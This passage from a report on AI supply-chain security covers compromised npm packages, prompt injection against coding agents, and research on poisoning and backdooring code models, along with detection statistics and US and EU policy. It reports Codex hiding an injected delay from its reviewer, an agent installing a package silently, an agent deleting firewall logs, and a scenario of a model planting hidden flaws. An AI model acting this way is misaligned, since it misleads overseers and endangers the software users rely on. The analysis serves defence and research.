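|---|---|---|
| Replacing stolen credentials | A developer's stolen credential sat in criminals' records for seven weeks | Failed |
| Review of code changes | The intruder pushed changes from a compromised GitHub account | Failed |
| Signature on the package | Red Hat's own publishing system built and signed the infected version | Failed |
| Removal from npm | Red Hat removed the infected versions after the disclosure | Limited the exposure |
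| Red Hat's release process | No console release fell in that period, and the process strips installation scripts | Held |
| Fixed version numbers | The contractor's project would have to accept a new version automatically | Scenario |
| Blocked installation scripts | The contractor's computer would have to run the package's script | Scenario |
| The contractor's permissions | The stolen keys would have to allow changes to the utility's website | Scenario |
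| The utility's approval | Staff would have to accept the altered website, or never see the change | Scenario |
| Separate networks | The website would have to connect to the computers that control the pumps | Scenario |

The seven-week figure comes from Tenable. On 3 June, Red Hat was still checking whether any of its product builds contained the infected versions, though it had found no reason for customers to act.

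The intruder got past the first three barriers with a single credential. Once the intruder could add code as a trusted developer, the publishing system treated that code as Red Hat's own. The remaining barriers belong to several organisations, so one stolen credential is much less likely to get an intruder past all of them.

The attack would have had many chances to get past the sixth barrier. Upwind's *Miasma* estimates that the affected packages had 80,000 to 117,000 downloads a week, or about 480 to 700 an hour. Many of those downloads come from automatic build systems, and a project that names an exact older version would not have received the infected one. But an attacker who steals keys from the projects that did receive it can later search them for one that belongs to a utility's contractor.

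If the attack got that far, the most likely harm would be stolen customer data or a broken website. To flood a treatment plant, the attacker would also need a connection from the website to the plant's controllers and knowledge of how the plant works. These requirements protect a ministry less, because its website and databases may be what the attacker wants.

### What it means to trust a folder

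When researchers report that an agent obeyed a malicious file, vendors often reply that the user had to grant trust first. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a flaw that let a project's settings run commands when someone opened the project with Amazon Q, but said this "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". An October 2025 AWS notice, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), said that a prompt injection needed an open chat and "intentional access to a malicious file".

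The security company Wiz, which found the 2026 flaw, described it differently. SC Media reports that the extension ran the commands automatically, without the user's consent. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a developer can agree to trust a project without being asked to approve the particular commands hidden in its settings. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a fix on 12 May.

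NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library wrote new instructions for OpenAI's Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to a program and didn't mention it in its summary for the reviewer. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised library. That seems fair about access, because the library could already run code, and programmers have always taken a risk when they run a stranger's code. It is less fair about the consequences, because Codex also misled the reviewer who was supposed to catch the change.

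The reply is weaker where the attacker has supplied only text. Once a user has worked in the Downloads folder, Codex trusts everything in it, including files that arrive later, so the user may have agreed weeks before the malicious file existed. With the abandoned browser server, a developer approves web browsing, but the agent can end up running any command on the machine.

In October 2025 AWS acknowledged that some commands that opened malicious files could run without human confirmation. A developer who asks an agent to search a project may well give it "intentional access" to every file inside, but has hardly agreed to let it follow instructions in them. Meaningful consent would require the tool to show the command and its source just before running it.

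### Remedies in the developer's workflow

Narrow permissions would have been the most effective defense in the Amazon Q and Cline cases. The Amazon Q attacker could not have used a token that lacked permission to add code to the extension's repository, and an attacker could have done little with Cline's bug-sorting assistant if it had been unable to run commands. Cline has removed the assistant and says any future automation will have read-only access. It has also stopped its publishing jobs from using shared storage.

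Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to selected files. Microsoft has announced a sandboxing system called MXC. Hackaday doubts that it will help enough, because agents often hold their users' tokens for email, cloud services and code repositories. Even if the sandbox protects the laptop, the agent can use those tokens to delete everything the user has in the cloud. The tokens therefore need limits too, and an agent that reads strangers' bug reports should not hold a publishing token.

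An approved package list lets an agent install only software that someone in the company has checked. This would block invented and unclaimed names, and most abandoned servers. It would probably also have stopped PromptMink, if the reviewer had checked the bait package's dependencies. US and allied security agencies recommend such lists. The lists take work to maintain, and a developer who waits three days for approval of a harmless package will be tempted to bypass them.

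The list should approve specific versions, not just package names, because Miasma infected packages that companies had good reason to trust. Microsoft advises using known-good versions and delaying automatic upgrades until someone has validated the new ones. A 24-hour wait would have avoided Cline's bad release, which was available for about eight hours, and the May attack on durabletask, which lasted less than two hours. It would not have helped with PromptMink, whose bait stayed online for months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to approve urgent ones, such as October's repairs to PHP, on the same day.

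Human approval of releases could have stopped the Amazon Q attack, since a person who read the change would probably have questioned an instruction to delete the user's files. But the reviewer has to read the change itself, not the agent's description of it. In one session that Glow examined, the agent received an npm notice that a package was obsolete and installed it without telling the user. Approval also has to be the only way to publish. Anyone with Cline's stolen token could publish a new version directly to npm, so an approval step inside Cline's own process would not have stopped that attack.

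A signed build comes with a cryptographic record of the source code and publishing job that produced it. Cline now publishes its npm releases only through a system that creates these records and uses short-lived permissions instead of a permanent token. With this system, there would have been no old token to steal, and a version published any other way would have lacked the record. The record helps users only if they or their software check for it.

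The infected Red Hat packages passed this check because their signatures were authentic. A signature shows where a package was built, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company meant to build it. Kurmi recommends requiring a second person to review every change before it enters a project's main code. A signature would then be stronger evidence that the company intended the build, because an intruder would need to control two accounts or get a malicious change past the reviewer.

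Properly replacing stolen credentials would have mattered just as much. Cline's team acted within half an hour of Khan's disclosure but still left the attacker with a working key. The team now tests whether an old credential has stopped working, rather than relying on the management page.

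## Poisoned coding models and the scenario of backdoors across an economy

The attackers in those campaigns had to reach each victim through a package, a file or an update. Someone who corrupted a coding model in training would not need to, because the model would pass its flaws to every programmer who used it. Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with a fictional attack of this kind, set in late 2028 and described in enough detail to check against evidence.

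### The 2028 scenario

In this scenario, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies by 2028, and a handful of coding agents produce nearly all of it. Chinese intelligence officers have spent billions of dollars breaking into one program at a time, and decide to corrupt one of the agents instead. They use deceptive emails to steal the logins of several engineers at an AI company, study how the company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The company then trains its next model on that material.

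The new model writes normal code for most users. When it recognises American software, it sometimes adds a subtle flaw, such as a mistake in how a program checks a login. The flaws are rare enough that the model's overall error rate looks normal for AI-written code. Millions of programmers start using the model within weeks, and the officers use the flaws to take control of financial, military and industrial systems. Researchers at the AI company discover the corruption nine months later. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so government and industry have to rewrite years of software.

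The story depends on several assumptions:

- A few models write most new code, including the code in important systems.
- The attacker can get enough poisoned data past the company's filters.
- A large model learns the behaviour from that data and keeps it through later training.
- The behaviour can be subtle, with varied flaws that appear only in chosen surroundings.
- Testers, reviewers and users notice nothing for months.
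- The attacker can find the flaws in finished programs before anyone else does.

The assumption about AI-written code is already close to true at some companies. Banerjee and Aarne based their 95% figure on a statement by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that AI wrote all of his contributions in December 2025. That was weak evidence because it covered only one engineer, but Anthropic has since said that AI writes more than 90% of the code across the company. Other companies report much lower shares, and nobody has published a figure for utilities.

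### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including all the largest, trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens at the largest size. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

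The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1%, a share used in earlier research, would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

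The success of the poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, a frontier model would be no safer from poisoning than a small one.

But producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and it would not help an attacker break into a bank. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether either behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

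### From gibberish to weak code

In the best-known experiment with weak code, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when a prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities by as much as fivefold, and safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can hold such a backdoor, but because the researchers controlled the training, it doesn't show that an outsider could insert one.

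Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, used a similar code task to test whether larger models learn more from poisoned data. They took 24 freely available models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and trained each further on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. In separate tests of harmful answers and political bias, larger models clearly learned more from the poisoned examples. The trend was similar for insecure code, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.13 at the end of training).

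The code result became statistically significant when the researchers left out Gemma 2, a family of Google models in which the larger versions seemed to learn less. Leaving out a family after seeing its results is a questionable way to reach significance, though they reported the results both with and without Gemma 2. Most of the OpenAI models they tested did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. Banerjee and Aarne cite this work and Souly's as evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor, but that evidence is only suggestive for weak code.

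*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test of the whole route. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The poison was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. Each agent had 32 tries at every test prompt, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

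With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. With the other kind, it succeeded on 10.5% even for the largest. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a company that measured only its new model's abilities would have had no reason to suspect anything.

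In these results, the behaviour survived all the later training and was harmful, which Souly and colleagues had not shown. The results also suggest that 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every purpose. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the weaker trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%, in a single training run. A 1.4% success rate could still be useful to a patient attacker if the poisoned model answers millions of requests a day.

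Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give another reason to think that complicated behaviour requires more training on poisoned examples. They trained models to favour one politician, but only with certain users. After about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples, three versions favoured the politician in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger this behaviour. By contrast, a backdoor with one fixed trigger and one fixed response worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

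It is less clear whether poisoning persists more in larger models. It did in Hu's experiment, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite when they trained models to prefer one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Perhaps ordinary training overwrites a preference more easily than a response to a trigger that is absent from the training data. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the trends may not hold there.

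The command in Hu's experiment was also a fixed piece of text that the model could memorise. The 2028 model has the harder task of understanding an unfamiliar program, inventing a flaw that fits it and making the flaw look like an honest mistake. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that poisoned web text can teach this. This is the largest gap in the evidence for the scenario. More capable models might be able to learn the task, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it presumably also knows how to weaken it.

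### DeepSeek-R1 and the control system in Tibet

A model can also write less secure code in certain contexts without anyone having planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a freely available Chinese model. The security company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, all irrelevant to the task. It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the answers for security. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

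When the prompt didn't describe what the code was for, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community without any real login check, so strangers could open the administrator's page. Its code for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

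The Tibet figure is uncertain. It comes from fifty tasks sent five times each, so 27.2% is 68 of 250 programs, where the normal rate would give about 48. Among 121 descriptions, about six would differ from the baseline by chance at the usual 5% threshold. CrowdStrike also doesn't give the rate for an industrial control system with no place named, so some of the increase may come from the type of system rather than the mention of Tibet. Still, the rate rose for several politically sensitive subjects, which chance alone would not easily explain.

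CrowdStrike found no evidence of intent and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that these associations made its code less secure. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan.

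This is useful evidence for the 2028 scenario that the quality of a model's code can depend on whom the code is for, and that users may not notice, since R1 had been available for ten months when CrowdStrike published its findings. Investigators can find such a pattern as CrowdStrike did, by keeping the task the same and changing only the customer, although CrowdStrike had a good idea of which subjects to try.

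### Getting poisoned data into a training set

AI companies discard most of the web text they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly developed model, describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules cut them to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number. An attacker who floods the web with near-copies of one text would lose most of them when duplicates are removed.

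Graf and colleagues simulated planting poisoned comments on other people's websites, without posting any, to estimate how much would remain. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives 0.13%.

At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which automated posting could manage. Hu's weakest attack, which uses 2,500 documents, would take about 1.9 million pages, and the strongest, which uses 500,000, would take about 385 million. So filters not designed to stop poison may still make comments an impractical route for attacks that aim at more than gibberish. An attacker who uploads whole code repositories controls every line in them and would probably lose less to filtering, but Graf's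 estimate doesn't cover code.

Filters protect less against poisoned text that looks good. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one widely used set of rules accepted poisoned documents from two earlier experiments more often than the clean versions, because such rules check the form of a text and not what it teaches. Companies can also look for poison directly. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate samples of their training data, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though the share in web text would be thousands of times smaller.

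Poisoned data is even harder to filter out when it is disguised. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model rewrote every example. Defenders could not filter it out even when they knew exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as a danger mainly for post-training data, which usually only an insider can access.

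They also cite a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. If their account is right, one person working alone poisoned a leading model. But the poisoning made the model refuse less, which is very different from making it plant flaws in other people's software.

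### What intruders reached at Anthropic

The officers in the scenario read the company's filters first, so they don't have to rely on luck. An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 gives some idea of how hard that would be. Cathedral, a start-up that does cyber work for the US military and government, was taking part in a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried to get in for a few days without success, then deployed AI agents that succeeded within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies.

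The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that some of the messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

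This is mixed evidence for the scenario. Cathedral got past the outer defences quickly, and a senior US official warned that foreign intelligence services could use similar weaknesses. But the agents did not enter the systems on which Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days on the company's own software before it turned to outside tools, which suggests the core systems were harder to enter.

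The 2028 attackers, however, would need only to learn how the filters work, which people discuss in meetings and messages. They would not need to change any weights or source code. Nobody has reported that Cathedral saw anything about filters. The scenario also requires lasting access to several engineers' accounts, whereas Cathedral lost access within a day. A state service might hide better than a start-up that meant to report what it found, or it might set off the same alarms.

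### Finding 10,000 extra flaws

If the attack succeeds and the poisoned model goes on sale, detection depends on how the flaws are spread. In an invented example, programmers make 100 million code changes with the model, and 2% of them, or two million, would contain a security flaw even without the backdoor. The backdoor adds 10,000 more, which raises the rate to 2.01%.

To detect the rise, investigators could check one group of changes from the suspect model and another from a clean one. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real difference, each group needs about

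n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

changes, where p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two risks. Now suppose all the extra flaws fall in 1% of contexts, such as code for federal contractors, and that the investigators know which 1%.

| | All changes | The known 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 100 million | 1 million |
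| Flawed anyway | 2 million (2%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Added by the backdoor | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New flaw rate | 2.01% | 3% |
| Changes to check in each group | about 31 million | about 3,800 |

Both columns have the same number of extra flaws, but the difference between the rates is 100 times larger in the second. Because the formula squares that difference, investigators need roughly 8,000 times fewer checks there. If an expert takes an hour to check each change, the checks in the first column would take about 31,000 working years, and those in the second, which covers only the known contexts, would take about four.

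Counting flaws across all of a model's output is therefore almost useless against a careful attacker. Defenders should group the code by customer and purpose, then compare how often flaws appear in each group. A model's maker can rarely do this for a waterworks or a ministry, because it doesn't have their code. Those customers can run the test themselves by giving the model the same tasks with and without the details that identify them. The answers without those details serve as the baseline, so the customers don't need a second model that they trust.

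Real investigators would not know which 1% to look at. If they divided the code into 100 categories and tested each at the 5% level, about five would look suspicious by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would require checking about 9,100 changes per group in every category, or 1.8 million in all, which is still a small fraction of 62 million. This estimate assumes that one of the categories matches the attacker's target. The checkers would also miss some flaws, and if they missed half, the 3,800 would grow to about 7,700.

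An attacker could aim at a much narrower target, such as one ministry, and then only tests that resemble that ministry's code would find the backdoor. But a backdoor that narrow would not threaten a whole economy, and the more widely the flaws spread, the more organisations can detect them.

Defenders can test a model for particular flaws instead of counting them. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that gives a model many harmless prompts and looks for the same insecure structure recurring in its responses. The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger. Across 117 models with four types of attack, it distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with more than 97% accuracy.

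Defenders have to specify in advance which kinds of flaw to look for, though, and Yan and colleagues tested three well-known ones. The method is suited to catching an attacker who trains a model to make one kind of mistake. The 2028 model makes many different mistakes, each fitted to the program at hand, so they might have no common structure to find. Lamerton and Roger found that more general audits, in which testers question a model without knowing what to look for, can miss implanted behaviour altogether.

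### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Two real supply-chain attacks show how far a hidden backdoor can spread and how people discover it. The SolarWinds backdoor of 2020, which the US government later traced to Russian intelligence, reached about 18,000 customers. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, after spending more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer. The backdoor could have given an attacker access to a vast number of servers.

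| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | 2028 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker corrupted | One company's updates | One open-source tool | One coding model |
| Reach | About 18,000 customers | Mostly test versions of several Linux systems | Software from millions of programmers |
| Time to discovery | About nine months | About five weeks | Nine months |
| Who found it | A security company investigating its own break-in | An engineer investigating slow logins | The model's maker |
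| What had to go | The infected updates | Two versions of the tool | Possibly all code written with the model |

The security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds backdoor after noticing an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. Neither was reading the code in search of a backdoor. A weak login check planted by a coding model does nothing unusual until someone exploits it, so defenders are less likely to notice it by chance before an attack begins.

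A backdoor can also reach many systems without harming them. The White House said in February 2021 that the SolarWinds intruders had gone further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the organizations that received the update. Breaking in and staying hidden took skilled people, and the intruders chose the victims they cared about most. A country with 10,000 secret flaws in American software would also be limited by its number of skilled people, unless it had AI agents to do that work, as Cathedral's 12 hours suggest it soon might.

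Repair would be the worst part of the 2028 attack. Once investigators had identified the SolarWinds and XZ backdoors, anyone could check for an infected version and remove it. Flaws from a poisoned model would share no version number and might not resemble one another.

Replacing a poisoned model with a clean one would not end the problem either, because the clean model could go on spreading flaws that the poisoned one had planted. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write less secure code when the code around it is insecure. In C and C++, which are used in much embedded equipment, the security of the agents' code differed by an average of 35.4% between secure and insecure surroundings. The agents recognised the existing defect in at least 64.2% of cases and still copied it, often to match the project's style.

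A complete rewrite still seems excessive. Companies that kept records would know which changes the model had made, and other AI models could search those changes for flaws. The search would also find many of the two million ordinary flaws.

### Code review and competing models

Automatic tests are weak protection against planted flaws, because they mainly check that a program performs its intended functions. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent-written code that passed its basic checks but failed to make the program secure. In 24% of these cases, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability. Nobody had poisoned these agents, but a deliberate flaw of the same kind would presumably pass too.

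Careful human review would catch more, but reviewers already miss part of the ordinary 2%, and a planted flaw that looks like an honest mistake should get past them about as often. Review therefore reduces the number of planted flaws but doesn't stop the attack. A reviewer who finds such a flaw has no reason to suspect the model, so they correct it and move on.

Competition between AI companies is a better defence. If the poisoned model writes a quarter of new code, the other three quarters are unaffected, and a company can use one supplier's model to review code written by another's. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained by a different company to overlook the planted flaws. Banerjee and Aarne's scenario realistically includes a "handful" of agents, but the attackers corrupt only one of them.

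Souly's result suggests a weakness in this defence. Competing companies collect much of the same public text and code. If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model of any size, one set of poisoned repositories could affect several models at once, and the model reviewing the code might miss the weaknesses that the model writing it had learned to produce. The companies' filters and later training differ, so the same poison would probably not work equally well on every model. Nobody seems to have tested this with weak code.

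### Cheaper ways to get in

A poisoned model may also not be worth the trouble for an attacker. In the invented example, the backdoor adds 10,000 flaws to the two million that programmers and models produce by accident, an increase of half a percent. An intelligence service with a good flaw-finding model could search for the accidental flaws today, as researchers did with PHP. It would not need spies inside an AI company or have to wait for the next training run, and no one could trace the flaws back to it.

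Planted flaws are more useful to an attacker than accidental ones only if the attacker knows where to look. If the model always makes the same kind of mistake, the attacker can find it quickly in any program, but so can a scanner like Yan's, and one discovery exposes the rest. Varying the flaws leaves defenders with no common pattern to search for, but the attacker then has to hunt for each flaw almost as if it were accidental. In closed software such as a bank's internal systems, the attacker may not even be able to see the code. Tools such as Mythos Preview and CodeMender look for flaws of every origin, and their users may repair planted ones without learning that they were planted.

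Stealing a credential is even easier than poisoning a model. Someone who took over the publishing token for Cline, a coding assistant, released an altered version that was downloaded about 4,000 times in one morning. The attacker didn't need to know how to train a model and could choose exactly what the altered software did.

A poisoned model would mainly appeal to a government that wants access to many systems for years and can tolerate several failures. But nobody has demonstrated one of the steps that outsiders would need to corrupt a leading company's model through public data. A smaller attack does not need that step, because anyone can download a free model, train it further and publish the result under an attractive name. The 2024 experiments suggest that whoever controls this training can teach the model to write insecure code on cue. Such a copy would reach far fewer programmers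 than Claude or Codex, but some of its users might be organisations that cannot send their code to an outside company, which would include many armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure.

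## Rules and proposals for keeping these systems trustworthy

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The act for 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, according to *The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026). A ban by country would not stop a tampered-with copy of an American model, but other parts of the act deal with tampering more generally. Security agencies have also published advice for infrastructure operators. Most of these measures protect the model and the software around it, and few check whether the information fed to the system is true.

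### What Congress told the Pentagon to do

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the US Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a single cybersecurity policy for all its AI systems. The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the policy was due in mid-June 2026. It must cover prompt injection, model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides a program in the file that stores a model. This list covers three of the four routes of manipulation but omits false data. However, the policy must also set standards for protecting AI systems against "unauthorized manipulation", which the Pentagon could interpret as including false data.

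*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework of security rules to guard against insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, with the strictest protection for the most capable AI systems. The Pentagon must then change its contracting rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it have to follow the framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls this "an important first" and explains in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the rules are also meant to become part of the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors.

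Congress defined the protected technology to include a system's source code, weights, training data and the software used to test whether it is trustworthy. The test software belongs in the definition because an attacker who can alter the test can get a poisoned model approved.

The definition mentions only data used to develop an AI system, not data the system works on afterwards, so an entry in a target database probably falls outside it. It also covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. If a contractor uses a commercial coding agent to write ordinary logistics software, the agent isn't covered because the Pentagon acquires only the software.

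A third provision, section 1533, sets up a team to assess AI models. Basumallik and colleagues report that the team's standard assessment is due in June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to apply it to every major AI system. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful system with only a few dozen users might never get the standard assessment. Maven easily qualifies, but the January 2028 deadline is 22 months after the first strikes on Iran.

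### How much of this has happened

There is little public evidence of whether the Pentagon has met these requirements. Section 1513 required a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself or for the new contract rules. Section 1512 required a report on the Pentagon's AI security to two congressional committees by 31 August, but did not require any of it to be published. The act also required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to prepare for more advanced AI. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the committee existed. They note that the Pentagon did not have to announce it, so the lack of public material doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline.

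The Pentagon's leaders have made clear that they favor speed. Section 1513 requires the defense secretary to weigh the security benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI down. Three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues expect him to favor speed when he weighs the new requirements too, unless Congress pushes back. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers is good for security, but adopting models quickly leaves less time to test each one.

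The House version of the 2027 defence bill, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). It would also have the department try out near-real-time cyber monitoring in its command-and-control systems (MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*). This could help catch an intruder in a network like NGC2. The House bill also calls for faster security approval of AI models. The Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents and standardise how the armed services assess cyber risk (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*).

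Negotiators were still finishing the joint text in early December, so it was not yet clear which of these provisions would survive. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the text could appear within days. Lawmakers seem to doubt that passing the provisions is enough. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds concern in both chambers about whether the Pentagon carries out reforms, and notes that the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet objectives.

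### Advice for power stations and waterworks

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance for plants that use AI near physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, test and govern it, and build in ways for it to fail safely.

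The agencies' most useful advice is about which way data flows. A waterworks should send its readings out to the AI system and give it no standing connection back. An intruder who takes over the AI can then produce a bad recommendation but can't open a valve. If an AI system does control equipment, the plant should have points where a person steps in and be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

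These measures limit the harm from all four routes but don't close any of them. They also deal with false data better than the Pentagon provisions do. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear. If someone falsified a tank's level reading, staff could then catch the error by looking into the tank.

CISA and its partners also want operators to ask suppliers for a list of each product's software components, and to ask where its AI models run and whether operators can switch the AI off. The answers would reveal AI inside a product, but not whether AI wrote the product's ordinary code. The component list also would not show a small change in that code. For example, a pump program that tests for a level of exactly four metres has the same list as one that tests for four metres or more.

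### Advice on AI agents

Six agencies from five countries, led by Australia's cyber-intelligence agency (the Australian Signals Directorate), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give agents broad access. But they also write in the opening that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". If so, some organisations are already using agents in ways the agencies advise against.

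In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider is authorised to request this. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every action instead of once at start-up, keeping agents from writing to logs, and requiring a person's approval for high-stakes steps. They treat filters that look for prompt injections as only a partial defence. Putting permissions ahead of filters seems right, since limits on permissions still work after an injection gets past a filter.

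Limits on permissions protect much less against a poisoned coding model, because it can plant a flaw in the code it is allowed to write.

### Binding rules in Europe

The American guidance for infrastructure is voluntary, while two European Union laws adopted in 2024 carry fines. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU, including industrial controllers. Manufacturers have to assess security risks, list their main software components and supply security updates. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers are responsible under this law for faulty code whether a person or a model wrote it.

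The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems must, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to mislead. As passed, the act applies these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A coding agent that writes a controller's program is probably not itself a safety component, so these duties would not apply to it. The act exempts purely military products.

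### Signed weights, step by step

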